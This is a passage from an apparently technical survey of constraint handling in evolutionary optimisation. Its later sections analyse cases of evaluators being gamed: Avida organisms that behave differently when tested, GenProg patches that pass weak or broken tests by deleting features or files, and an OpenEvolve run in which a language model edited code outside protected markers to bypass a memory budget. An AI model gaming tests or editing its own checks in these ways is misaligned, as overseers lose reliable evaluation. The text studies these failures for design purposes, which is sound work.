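For a normally distributed load, the true probability would be about 0.00003 per cent. The bound is much higher because it has to cover every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, including a load that is exactly 100 with probability 4/104 and 89.6 otherwise. The next table shows how low the mean load must be to meet stricter limits if the standard deviation stays at 2.

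| Permitted risk α | Highest mean load, distribution unknown | Highest mean load, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 91.3 | 96.7 |
| 1% | 80.1 | 95.3 |
| 0.1% | 36.8 | 93.8 |
| 0.01% | none | 92.6 |

The Chernoff bound falls much faster as the mean load moves away from the limit, but it needs more information. Xie and colleagues' version requires the item weights to be independent and to vary within ranges of equal width.

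Their simplest algorithm ranks candidates much as Deb's rules do, so no profit can compensate for too high a risk. A second algorithm treats profit and risk as two objectives and keeps the best trade-offs it finds. It was significantly better throughout. On one problem with 100 items, each weighing up to 50 units more or less than expected, it earned these average profits over 30 runs:

| Permitted risk α | Profit with Chebyshev | Profit with Chernoff |
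|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14,501 | 12,059 |
| 0.1% | 11,831 | 11,788 |
| 0.01% | 8,132 | 11,548 |

With no uncertainty, the best possible profit was 16,047. Part of the loss comes from the Chebyshev bound rather than the safety requirement. If each of n items weighs at most 50 units more than expected, the load can exceed its mean by at most 50n. At α = 0.1 per cent, the Chebyshev rule requires more spare capacity than that for any selection of fewer than about 330 items. Reserving 50n units instead would therefore have ruled out overloading and left more room for profitable items.

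Safety requirements can reduce performance by much less. In *Evolutionary Algorithm for Chance Constrained Quadratic Multiple Knapsack Problem* (2025), raising the required confidence from 90 to 99 per cent lowered profit by 1.7 per cent on one problem, and by 3.5 per cent when the weights were twice as uncertain. *On the Use of Bi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms for the Stochastic MKP* (2026) considers knapsacks whose capacities change during the search.

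The bound can depend heavily on the assumption of independence. Suppose the load of 90 consists of 25 items, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. If their weights vary independently, the total has a standard deviation of 2, as above. If rain soaks all of them together, the standard deviation could be as high as 10, which would raise the bound from 3.8 to 50 per cent.

### Selection favours lucky measurements

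When the program is given the true means and variances, the Chebyshev bound holds for whichever candidate is selected. If it has to measure the constraint, a candidate can pass by chance, and a bound on the error for one candidate gives a much weaker guarantee for the candidates that survive selection.

If a candidate is outside the limit by two standard deviations of the measurement error, and the error is normally distributed, it passes about 2.3 per cent of the time. If the search produces 1,000 such candidates, about 23 pass. The chance that at least one has passed is about 50 per cent after 30 candidates and about 90 per cent after 100.

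If breaking the limit improves the score, those 23 are likely to become parents, and each of their offspring beyond the limit could also pass by chance when it is measured. A program that keeps its best candidate and never measures it again may keep a false pass until the end of the run.

A limit on the risk of one trial also does not, by itself, limit the risk of a whole run. If each of 1,000 trials has a 1 per cent risk of a violation, the run will have ten violations on average.

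### Remeasurement and safety margins

Averaging several independent measurements makes lucky passes rarer. *Analysis of Different Types of Regret in Continuous Noisy Optimization* (2016) notes that averaging r measurements divides the noise variance by r. Averaging four therefore halves the standard deviation. The candidate in the example is then four standard deviations outside the limit and passes about 0.003 per cent of the time.

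Remeasuring only the 23 candidates that passed takes fewer measurements, and on average about 0.5 of them would pass again. The program has to judge them by the new measurement alone, because the first readings are biased toward passing by the selection. If it averages the two readings, about 1.4 of the 23 get through.

*A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints* (2026) describes an algorithm that takes more samples when many candidates are tied with the leader, a sign that noise is affecting the ranking. It also keeps some "maybe feasible" candidates in the population, because the optimum is often near the limit. This approach is reasonable in a simulator, but in safe optimisation each extra measurement of a doubtful candidate risks an accident. Measuring again also can't correct for a sensor that always reads low, or expose candidates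 that behave differently under test, as some digital organisms have done.

A safety margin moves the pass mark inside the real limit. ISO/IEC (2012), an international guide to measurement uncertainty, describes choosing the margin as a balance between accepting bad items and rejecting good ones. With a margin of two standard deviations of the measurement error, the candidate from the earlier example passes only 0.003 per cent of the time. But a safe candidate one standard deviation inside the limit now fails 84 per cent of the time, and the best solutions are often that close to the limit.

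The margin should depend on how many candidates the search will measure. It has to be about 3.9 standard deviations for a 95 per cent chance that none of 1,000 candidates at the very edge of the limit passes, and about 5.3 for a million candidates. A long search therefore needs only a somewhat wider margin than a short one, provided that the errors are normally distributed. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution predicts, these margins are too small.

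### Learned models of feasibility

When nobody can write a constraint as a formula, a program can learn it from past results. Garate-Perez, López de Calle-Etxabe and Ferreiro (2025) did this in *Data-Driven Differential Evolution in Tire Industry Extrusion* for a machine that shapes rubber for tyres, using data from Continental France. After each start-up, the machine produces scrap until the rubber reaches a steady shape. They looked for settings that shorten this period.

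The data covered 5,821 labelled start-ups, of which only 33 per cent had reached a steady shape. A classifier learned to predict from the settings whether a start-up would succeed. On start-ups held back for testing, it scored 0.87 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A second model predicted how long a successful start-up would take. An evolutionary search then tried settings on the two models and heavily penalised those that the classifier predicted would fail.

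For the most common product, the predicted time fell from 24.8 to 9.9 seconds. Garate-Perez and colleagues expect an average reduction of 65 per cent over all three products. Both figures are model predictions, and nobody had run the chosen settings on the plant. The time model is also fairly weak. Its rank correlation of 0.41 means it puts two start-ups in the right order about 70 per cent of the time.

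The test score measures the classifier's accuracy on settings that operators chose. The search compared about 30,000 candidates per run, and so favoured any whose time the model underestimated or whose failure the classifier missed. Selection on noisy measurements has the same problem, but remeasuring can't help here because the models return the same wrong prediction every time. Garate-Perez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully account for prediction errors. In this plant a wrong prediction mostly produces scrap rubber, so testing the chosen settings in a few real start-ups would be an affordable check.

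## Digital organisms that evolved past a mutation filter: Avida

The filters in the previous section let bad candidates through when a measurement was noisy or a model was wrong. A filter can also fail when every measurement is accurate, if candidates behave differently during the test than afterwards. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, ran into this problem in Avida, a software world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete.

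### How Avida works

Each digital organism in Avida is a short program that has to copy itself, and its fitness is how fast it does so. Nobody scores the candidates or picks the parents. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) describes the usual set-up, in which organisms live on a grid, one to a cell, and a simulated processor in each cell runs the organism's instructions one at a time. To reproduce, an organism sets aside memory for a child, copies its instructions there in a loop and splits the child off. Sometimes a random mutation changes one of the child's instructions. The child usually goes into a neighbouring cell, where it overwrites any organism already there.

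Processor time is limited. Each organism runs 30 instructions per round on average, but Avida divides the total in proportion to a number called merit. An organism raises its merit by performing tasks on random binary numbers that it reads from its surroundings. The standard version rewards nine logical tasks. The simplest flips every digit of a number, and doubles the organism's merit. The hardest, called EQU, marks the positions where two numbers have the same digit, and multiplies merit by 32. An organism can also copy itself faster by evolving a more efficient copying loop. Avida combines the two in one estimate:

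fitness = merit ÷ gestation time

Gestation time is the number of instructions an organism runs to produce one child. An organism with a merit of 10 and a gestation time of 400 therefore copies itself as fast as one with a merit of 5 and a gestation time of 200. If the first evolves the digit-flipping task, its merit rises to 20, and if its gestation time stays about the same, it copies itself about twice as fast as the other. Ofria, Adami and Collier point out in *Selective Pressures on Genomes in Molecular Evolution* that an organism that gets twice as much of the limiting resource as its competitors leaves twice as many offspring and soon dominates.

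Experimenters can also run an organism outside the population, on a separate copy of the processor called the Test CPU. There they can measure how fast a new mutant would copy itself before they let it in, which makes a filter easy to build.

### Ofria's filter and its repairs

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. Organisms benefit from performing tasks, which speeds up their copying, and from having a genome that mutations seldom damage. He wanted to study only the second benefit, so he tried to stop copying rates from improving. Lehman and colleagues describe his filter in a collection that Ofria co-wrote. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment. It deleted mutants that copied faster than their parents and left the rest in the population.

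Copying rates stayed flat at first, as Ofria expected, and then started to rise. He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers and to copy themselves faster than their ancestors the rest of the time. The filter deleted only mutants that copied too fast, so a mutant that didn't copy itself during the test always passed.

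Organisms could evolve past the filter without one very lucky mutation. Suppose a mutation stops an organism from copying itself when it reads the numbers used in the test. Those numbers rarely come up in the main population, so the mutation barely affects its replication there. Its descendants then score zero in the test whatever their real speed, and the filter can't detect any later improvement in that family. It isn't clear from the account whether evolution took this route, but it would explain why the rates were flat for a while before they rose.

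Discover (2005) printed an earlier version of the story, based on an interview with Ofria, in which the organisms stopped processing numbers during the test. It does not say that they stopped copying. A filter that rejected mutants that fail to copy would have caught organisms that stopped altogether but missed those that only skipped their tasks, because these would have copied themselves at an ordinary speed in the test.

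Ofria's first fix was to draw the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population, so that organisms could not use them to recognise a test. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise because organisms now performed the helpful tasks only some of the time. This randomness probably came from the inputs, since Covert notes that programs in Avida are almost always deterministic. For example, a program that performs a task only when an input starts with a 1 will do so about half the time. It then has a 50 per cent chance of showing no improvement in the test, and if it passes, it can use the task in the population.

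The fix that finally worked dropped the separate test. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. An organism benefits from a task only by copying itself faster, which under this rule gets it deleted.

It also helps to compare organisms with distant ancestors, not just their parents. If a filter can't detect gains of less than 1 per cent and compares each organism only with its parent, 70 such gains in a row could double the copying rate undetected. The total gain over a distant ancestor soon becomes large enough to detect.

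Live tracking suits this problem because a short burst of fast copying does no harm, but tracking would catch a failure too late for a drone that must never hit a wall.

The account is first-hand and the mechanism at each stage is plausible, but it omits the copying rates, the number of runs, how long each repair lasted before it failed and how long Ofria tested the last one. The magazine version ends before the repairs and also comes from Ofria, so it isn't independent confirmation. The story is good evidence that such evasions can evolve, but it doesn't show how often designers should expect them. Avida is free to download, so someone could find out by running 50 populations under each version of the filter and counting how many get past it.

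### A model of repeated tests

An obvious response to organisms that perform a task only some of the time is to test each one more than once. The following model is an illustration and does not use data from Ofria's experiment. Suppose an organism performs the forbidden task with probability p on any occasion, independently of what it did before. To get past the filter, it must not perform the task in any of k tests. It then has one opportunity to benefit from the task in the population. The chance that it passes and then benefits is

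p(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 0, the organism always passes but never benefits, and if p is 1, it never passes. The best value lies in between, where the derivative, (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ · (1 − (k + 1)p), is zero. This happens at p = 1/(k + 1).

| Number of tests k | Best p | Chance of passing all tests | Chance of passing and benefiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.082 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.039 |
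| 99 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.0037 |

If p stayed at one half, going from one test to nine would cut the chance of passing and benefiting from 0.25 to about 0.001. But p can evolve, and with nine tests, organisms that perform the task one time in ten have a chance of 0.039, about 40 times as high. For large k, the best chance is roughly 0.37/(k + 1), so increasing the number of tests tenfold reduces it only about tenfold.

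The third column shows that an organism with the best p passes all the tests more than a third of the time, however many there are. So extra tests make the trait rarer in use but don't exclude it. That may be good enough if the designer cares about how often something happens, such as a program wasting processor time, but not if a single occurrence is unacceptable.

The tests also have to be independent. Repeating Ofria's original test nine times with the same inputs would have achieved nothing, because an organism that stopped copying on those inputs would have stopped every time. Remeasurement removes most false passes caused by noise, but it does not work here because the test measures the organism's behaviour correctly and the behaviour changes later.

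### Why a small leak matters

The model follows one organism, but in a long run some mutation usually gets past the filter, and inheritance then multiplies it. With 10,000 organisms and 45,000 generations, a mutation that arises once in a million births and passes the tests 1 per cent of the time would get through four or five times.

Whether these organisms spread depends on how often the filter tests their descendants. Suppose a task doubles the copying rate, and an organism performs it half the time, so that it copies itself 1.5 times as fast on average. Suppose also that a quarter of births carry a new mutation, as in Covert's experiments. Since the filter tests only new mutants, it deletes half of that quarter, or 12.5 per cent of the children. The family still grows by a factor of 1.5 × 0.875 = 1.31 per generation relative to the others. Unless bad luck wipes it out early, it can go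 from one organism in 10,000 to half the population in about 34 generations.

To stop this family from spreading, the filter would have to delete more than a third of its children. Testing mutants more often would not be enough, because only a quarter of the children are mutants. Testing every child once would work here, since half of them would fail, but it would not stop a family with a more valuable task. If the task quadruples the copying rate and the organism performs it a third of the time, the organism copies itself twice as fast on average and loses a third of its children to the test, so the family grows by a factor of 1.33.

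The designer therefore has to compare the filter's error rate with the reproductive advantage of the mutants it misses. A filter that catches half of all forbidden mutants may be adequate when the trait brings no benefit, because the rest will stay rare. But when the trait speeds up copying, the same filter may only delay the trait's spread.

### Filtering out harmful mutations

The opposite filter removes mutations that slow copying down. Richard Lenski, a biologist who works with both bacteria and Avida, described such a study in 2003. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) lists it among the "impossible" experiments that can be done with digital organisms, because the study tests every mutation before letting it enter the population. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) reports that populations adapted less well when harmful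 mutations were not allowed.

Covert's earlier dissertation gives the details. The program ran each mutated child on the Test CPU and compared its fitness with its parent's. If the mutation was harmful, one version of the filter restored the parent's genome. Another version mutated the child again, up to 100 times, until it had an allowed mutation. As a side effect, restoring the genome lowers the total number of mutations, while replacing harmful mutations raises the number of other kinds, including lethal ones.

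Covert therefore tried five versions. One also replaced lethal mutations, and two ignored mutations that changed fitness by less than 1 per cent. Each version had 50 populations of up to 10,000 organisms, with genomes of 50 instructions, and ran for about 45,000 generations. The comparison used the most common genotype at the end of each run.

The unfiltered populations ended with significantly higher fitness than those under any of the five filters. Under every filter, at least one population did as well as the best unfiltered ones, so high fitness was less likely but still possible. When Covert filtered out only lethal mutations, fitness did not differ significantly from that of the unfiltered populations, which suggests that the filtering procedure itself did not cause the lower fitness.

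Some harmful mutations make later beneficial ones possible. In one population, an early mutation made the copying loop slightly more efficient and spread widely, but it also made EQU difficult or impossible to evolve. A later mutation replaced this improvement and slowed copying, but it allowed EQU to evolve and earn its 32-fold bonus. A filter that compares each child only with its parent would have deleted this later mutation.

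Such cases are very rare. In a plain-language summary, Covert counts, across the 50 unfiltered populations, 36 harmful mutations that later combined with other mutations to give a large benefit. Only 11 of these were necessary for the population to continue evolving. By comparison, one of the filters replaced more than a million mutations in 200 sampled rounds. Nearly all the mutations that a filter like this removes are worthless, but nobody can tell in advance which few will matter. Tolerating infeasible candidates helped on the benchmark problem g12 for a similar reason.

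Covert also had to stop some errors from bypassing the filter. Some mutations damage an organism's copying loop, causing further errors whenever it copies itself. These errors can insert or delete instructions, which would have disrupted a filter designed to test one changed instruction at a time. Covert therefore sterilised every organism with such a fault, in both the filtered and unfiltered populations.

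Selection put much less pressure on this filter than on Ofria's. A mutant that got past Ofria's filter copied itself faster and took over, whereas a harmful mutation that got past Covert's would slow its carrier down, so selection would usually remove it. Covert's results therefore measure the drawbacks of a filter when selection would remove most of the same mutations anyway. They are not evidence that a filter of the same design would keep working when selection favours the mutations it removes.

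How much a filter on harmful mutations hinders evolution depends on the conditions. *Data from: Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations* (2013), the archive for the journal study, reports that raising or lowering the mutation rate substantially reduced or eliminated the long-term benefit of harmful mutations, but allowing organisms to exchange genetic material did not.

In very small populations, the same kind of filter can even help. LaBar and Adami (2017), in *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations*, ran 100 populations of 100 organisms for 100,000 generations, with and without a filter that removed harmful mutations. The median final fitness was 2.05 times that of the original organism with the filter and 1.85 times without it. In populations this small, slightly harmful mutations often spread by chance, and the filter prevents this. Population size alone may not explain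 why this result differs from Covert's, because LaBar and Adami also gave no reward for logical tasks, so an organism could improve only by copying itself more efficiently.

Organisms that evolved with the filter also lost more fitness once it was removed. LaBar and Adami moved the most common genotype from each run into new populations of 50 organisms, where harmful mutations could occur again. After 1,000 generations, genotypes from the filtered populations had lost a median of 5 per cent of their fitness, compared with 1 per cent for those from the unfiltered populations. In small populations that evolved without the filter, slightly harmful mutations made up about 11 per cent of all possible mutations, compared with 19 per cent in those that evolved with it. The share was higher with the filter because it removed such mutations before they could do any damage.

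## Test suites as constraints: GenProg and automatic program repair

The filter that Ofria's organisms evaded measured only how fast a mutant copied itself. Ordinary software often comes with hundreds of more detailed tests, each running the program on an input and checking the result. Programmers write these tests to catch mistakes, but a search can also use them to constrain the programs it evolves.

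GenProg, a system from the universities of Virginia and New Mexico, uses test suites to repair faulty C programs. The user supplies the program, at least one test that fails because of the bug, and some tests that pass. GenProg then looks for a patch, a change to the source code, that makes the program pass every test.

### How GenProg evolves a patch

In *GenProg* (2012), by Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, mutation works on whole statements, such as an assignment or a loop. It deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. Later versions replace a statement instead of swapping. GenProg copies every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably included it in another. Crossover combines the edits of two parents.

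GenProg also records which statements each test runs. It never changes a statement that the failing test doesn't reach, and it concentrates on those that only the failing test reaches. The fitness of a candidate is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

fitness = 1 × (originally passing tests that still pass) + 10 × (originally failing tests that now pass)

A candidate that doesn't compile scores zero. Suppose a program fails one test and passes five. The unmodified program scores 5, a patch that fixes the failing test but breaks the other five scores 10, and a patch that passes all six scores 15. Selection therefore favors the destructive patch over the original program. But GenProg accepts a patch only if it passes every test, so the destructive patch can become a parent but not the final repair. This combines leniency during the search with a strict check at the end, as recommended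 earlier for penalty methods.

Once a candidate passes, GenProg discards every edit that makes no difference to the tests. In the 2012 experiments, each run used 40 candidates and at most ten generations, and 77 per cent of trials on 16 programs produced a patch. On average, the search took about six minutes and the final patch was five lines long.

The test suite defines the feasible region, which contains every program that passes the tests, whatever the program does on other inputs. Researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests, and correct if it fixes the bug without breaking anything else.

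### An empty list, sleeping programs and deleted files

Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which evolved programs got good scores without performing their intended tasks. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counted as being in order. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, the same kind of omission as the missing limit on lens thickness.

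In another project, the fitness function limited each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which takes no processor time. A limit on elapsed time would have caught them, and Le Goues and colleagues suggest running the tests with a time-out.

In the third case, from other experiments, the fitness function compared a program's output with the correct output, which was stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were clearly broken. One of them had deleted the stored files when it ran, and the test function gave full marks when the files were missing.

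That deletion raised the scores of other candidates too, so the scores were no longer useful for selection. Counting a missing file as a failure would remove the reward for deleting it, but a single candidate could still ruin the scores of all the others. The files therefore also need to be stored where candidates cannot change them.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually solved the problem in every case, and that the search then produced properly improved programs. They do not say how many attempts this took.

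### The audit of 414 patches

GenProg's developers also tested it on 105 defects from eight large open-source programs, and reported in 2012 that it had fixed 55 of them. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran the tests on the published patches and checked whether the ones that passed were correct. They did the same for the related systems RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

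| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Patches that passed all the tests | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Most of GenProg's patches failed the tests meant to validate them, but faults in the testing software let GenProg accept them. Forty-four of the defects were in PHP, a programming language, and the script that runs PHP's tests is also written in PHP. GenProg ran this script on the patched version of PHP, so a bad patch could disrupt the script testing it. If the script crashed, GenProg could count the test as passed. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches actually passed the tests.

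Of the 78 test scripts for the image library libtiff, 73 checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and did not examine the image it produced. As a result, GenProg accepted 137 libtiff patches that gave wrong output on the test inputs.

Even among the 110 patches that did pass, only 5 were correct, and 104 (95 per cent) were equivalent to a single deletion of functionality. Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed its bug, so deleting the feature made that test pass without making any other test fail. Patches for a defect in the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. In libtiff, patches removed a badly written safety check, which reopened a security hole that allowed an attacker to run code.

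Creatures in Chromaria lost the ability to plant because nothing tested for it. In program repair, selection can even favour the loss of an untested feature, since removing a feature is often the easiest way to pass the failing test.

Qi and colleagues checked this explanation by building Kali, a system that searches systematically and can only remove functionality. On the benchmark's 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, while GenProg's evolutionary search found plausible patches for 18 and correct patches for 2.

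Some of the auditors were developing competing repair systems, but readers can check their verdicts because they supplied a test that exposes the error in every plausible patch they judged incorrect. GenProg's own developers had also chosen the defects, aiming to make a fair and realistic benchmark. However, 36 of the 105 "defects" turned out to be deliberate changes to the software, so there was no bug to fix.

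### Scores on held-out tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, also from 2015, Smith, Barr and colleagues measured correctness with a second set of tests that the repair system had no access to. Claire Le Goues, one of GenProg's main developers, was a co-author.

The experiment used 778 faulty student submissions for six short programs assigned in an introductory course. Each program had two test suites. An instructor had written one from the assignment, and a tool generated the other to cover every branch of a model solution. GenProg evolved patches against the instructor's tests, and the generated tests were held out to check the patches.

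GenProg found a patch for 466 of the 778 programs. The median patch passed 75 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7 per cent. RSRepair, then called TrpAutoRepair, had the same median and a mean of 72.1 per cent. When a program already passed most of its tests, both systems were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

This is overfitting, in which a candidate fits the tests used to select it better than it fits the task. For example, one of the six assignments was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program was right for five of the six possible orders of three different numbers, but returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. Using the generated tests this time, GenProg produced a patch that in effect added a rule to return the third number if the second is smaller than the first.

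Only one of the six generated tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first. Its third number is the median, so the patch passed all six tests. But for 6, 2 and 8, the patched program returns 8, and for 8, 6 and 2, it returns 2. The median is 6 in both cases. The patched program is right for four of the six possible orders, one fewer than before the patch.

Discarding unnecessary edits did not reduce overfitting. Smith and colleagues also combined several GenProg patches for the same program by taking a majority vote on each output, but this did not significantly improve the results.

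The students overfitted as well. They could see how many of the instructor's tests their programs passed, and their final programs did not score significantly better on the held-out tests than the automatic patches did. The students were beginners working on programs of about 13 to 24 lines, so the result is weak evidence about professional programmers or large systems.

### Why more search can find more wrong patches

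In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) compared how many correct and incorrect patches pass a test suite. They studied SPR and Prophet, which also test candidate patches until one passes but do not use evolution. They used the benchmark from the 2015 audit without the 36 deliberate changes, which left 69 defects, and tried 16 search spaces of different sizes for each defect.

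For 45 of the 69 defects, none of the search spaces contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no search space contained more than one correct patch. Incorrect patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times, and sometimes a thousand times, as common as correct ones. For PHP, they were only tens of times as common, probably because PHP has about 8,500 tests, more than ten times as many as any other program in the benchmark.

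Suppose a search space contains one correct patch and 200 incorrect ones that also pass the test suite. If the search meets them in random order, the first passing patch it finds has a 1 in 201 chance of being correct, or about 0.5 per cent. In a larger space with one correct patch and 400 such incorrect ones, the chance falls to about 0.25 per cent.

If the search space contains no correct patch, the search can only fail or return an incorrect one. A longer search makes an incorrect patch more likely, just as it made lucky measurements more likely in the search for safe candidates.

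Long and Rinard found that larger search spaces contained correct patches for more defects, but often led SPR and Prophet to find correct patches for fewer. The extra candidates took up testing time, and more incorrect patches passed the tests before the search reached a correct one.

A rising success rate can be misleading if the tests alone define success. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) reported that longer runs allowed GenProg to repair at least six more of the 105 defects. The paper counted a defect as repaired when a patch passed the tests, so the figure doesn't show how many of the extra patches were correct.

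Information from outside the test suite can make a passing patch more likely to be correct. Prophet learns what successful human patches tend to look like and first tries the candidates that resemble them. With its standard search space, the first patch to pass the tests was correct for 15 of the 69 defects. The figure was 11 for SPR, which searches the same space but orders candidates by hand-written rules.

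### What stronger tests changed

Qi and colleagues also repaired the faulty testing software, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran GenProg on each defect for which it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all wrong, for two of these defects. After they added a test for each of the two, it produced no patches.

The stronger tests worked well as a constraint, because they excluded every wrong patch the search had found. They did not help GenProg find correct ones, partly because GenProg can only rearrange existing statements. SPR's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's search space contained only 3 of those patches.

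The fitness function was another problem. Most of the defects had just one failing test, which a candidate either passed or failed. A partly correct patch usually scored no better than the original program, so selection could not favor it. A death penalty causes the same difficulty when every candidate is infeasible.

Broader test suites also improved the patches that systems did find. Smith and colleagues gave GenProg between a quarter and all of the instructor's tests, and the patches evolved with more tests passed more of the held-out tests. The source of the tests mattered even more. Patches evolved on the generated tests did much worse on the instructor's tests than patches evolved on the instructor's tests did on the generated ones, even though the generated suite covered every branch of the model solution.

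A tool can easily generate new test inputs, but Le Goues and colleagues pointed out in 2013 that it is often difficult to tell whether the program's output is right unless the program crashes. One option is to treat the unpatched program's output as correct. Tests built this way can catch a patch that breaks a working feature, as the gzip patches did. They are much less useful for detecting an incomplete repair, because the old output is wrong on the inputs affected by the bug.

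### The developers' response

GenProg's developers had discussed deletions before the audits. Seven of the 16 patches in the 2012 paper only deleted code, and Le Goues and colleagues argued that this was not necessarily harmful. For example, one patch to the directory server OpenLDAP removed the code for handling long message tags. The server uses only about 30 tags, all short, so it lost nothing in practice. The developers also defended switching off a feature to block an attack, but acknowledged that doing so could be harmful in other settings.

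GenProg's developers wrote in 2013 that, when the tests were inadequate, it was more likely to remove functionality than to introduce a new vulnerability. The 2015 audit by Qi and colleagues supports the first part, since nearly all the plausible patches removed functionality, but it also found patches that created security holes, often by deleting a check. According to Qi and colleagues, GenProg's developers knew about the faults in the testing software and were working to correct them, and libtiff's own developers had written that program's weak test scripts.

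Le Goues then worked on two studies of overfitting, the one with the student programs and a 2018 study by Le, Thung and colleagues. The 2018 study also found overfitting in systems that derive patches by logical analysis of the program instead of evolving them, so random mutation is not the only cause.

Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote in their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, that many of GenProg's original design decisions mattered less than its demonstration that a program could automatically generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. The audit found correct patches for two defects, which is consistent with this modest claim but not with the original figure of 55.

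The failure rates from 2015 do not apply to patches written by language models. A model can write new code, and it has learned from a large amount of human programming, which is the kind of outside information that helped Prophet. But a system that accepts whatever passes the tests still can't distinguish a correct patch from one that fails only on untested inputs. A team using such a system can estimate how often it accepts incorrect patches by withholding some tests from the search, as Smith and colleagues did. This works only if the team doesn't use those tests to choose patches, because they would then become part of the constraint and selection could overfit to them too.

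## Limits written in code that the search can edit: OpenEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine

GenProg could only delete, copy and move existing statements, and it still produced many patches that passed because of faults in the testing software. When a language model supplies the mutations, it can write any code, so an edit can also change the code that enforces a limit or the code that records whether a candidate kept to it.

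### How a language model evolves programs

FunSearch, an early system of this kind, evolved single functions, and AlphaEvolve extended the method to whole codebases. OpenEvolve is an open-source program modelled on AlphaEvolve. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, describe how it works. Each iteration has six steps:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. The archive is a grid that sorts programs by their length and by how unusual their code is, and each cell holds only the best program of its type. Several archives, called islands, evolve side by side and occasionally exchange programs, so that one early success does not take over the whole search.
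2. Write a prompt containing the instructions, the full text of the parent, and three to five other programs that score well or are unusual.
3. Ask the language model for an edit, which consists of a passage to find and the text to put in its place.
4. Apply the edit to the parent to make a new candidate.
5. Test the candidate in stages. The first stage checks that the program loads, the second runs it on a small sample of the benchmark, and the third uses a larger sample for candidates that did well enough on the small one.
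6. Store the candidate if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the program already there.

In one long run, about 12 per cent of the candidates passed all the stages. Testing in stages took roughly an eighth of the computation that fully testing every candidate would have taken.

### Two programs that discarded nothing

Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve to reduce the memory that language models use. When a model reads a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. For a long prompt, this cache can take up as much memory as the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens the model may discard from the cache.

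Each candidate policy had two functions. One scored every token's importance, and the other picked the k highest-scoring tokens, with k set by the memory budget. Fitness came from RULER, a benchmark of 13 tasks that require a model to find and use information in a long text.

Four runs of 500 iterations each started from the same simple policy. Two of them produced policies that kept all the tokens, although they were supposed to discard 88 per cent in the final test. Both policies scored 95.6 in that test, and the same model scored 95.7 with nothing discarded. The researchers found the problem when they checked which tokens the policies kept, because the scores looked too good.

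This happened because the language model had deleted five characters of code in both runs. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and the budget allows two. The original code rearranged the tokens so that the best two came last, then took the last two. The deleted characters selected those two, so without them the function returned all ten. The surrounding code kept whatever tokens the function returned without counting them.

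The two policies scored 68.2 and 27.0 with the missing characters restored and the budget enforced. ChunkKV, an existing policy designed by hand, scored 69.2, and the best policy in the study scored 84.6.

The false score also made selection useless for improving the policies. Once a policy keeps every token, the importance scores have no effect on the result, so the search can't tell a good scoring formula from a bad one. Honest policies can't compete either, because discarding tokens almost always lowers the score. (The low figure of 27.0 need not mean that the formula had decayed, since the two runs without the exploit reached only 28.9 and 20.6.)

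As with the evolved aircraft brakes, the evaluator had not detected the violation. Poudel and colleagues changed the evaluator to require exactly k different tokens, all from the prompt. It now rejects any other output as invalid instead of giving it a low score.

### An edit outside the markers

The researchers also wrote a new starting program with a smaller editable part. Comments marked the beginning and end of the scoring formula, and the function that picked the top k tokens was outside these markers. According to a note in the program, the markers protected the scoring logic.

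If OpenEvolve had enforced the markers, the budget would have been as secure as the linear constraints in GENOCOP. Fixed code would have picked k tokens whatever formula the search produced, so no candidate could have kept more than k.

Poudel and colleagues started three runs of 1,500 iterations with this program, two of which stalled. In the run that finished, the best policy at iteration 1,073 scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the best policy in the study, while discarding 83 per cent of the tokens. At iteration 1,264 a new policy took the lead with 95.6, about the same score as a model that discards nothing. The language model had rewritten the off-limits function and again deleted the code that took only the last k tokens.

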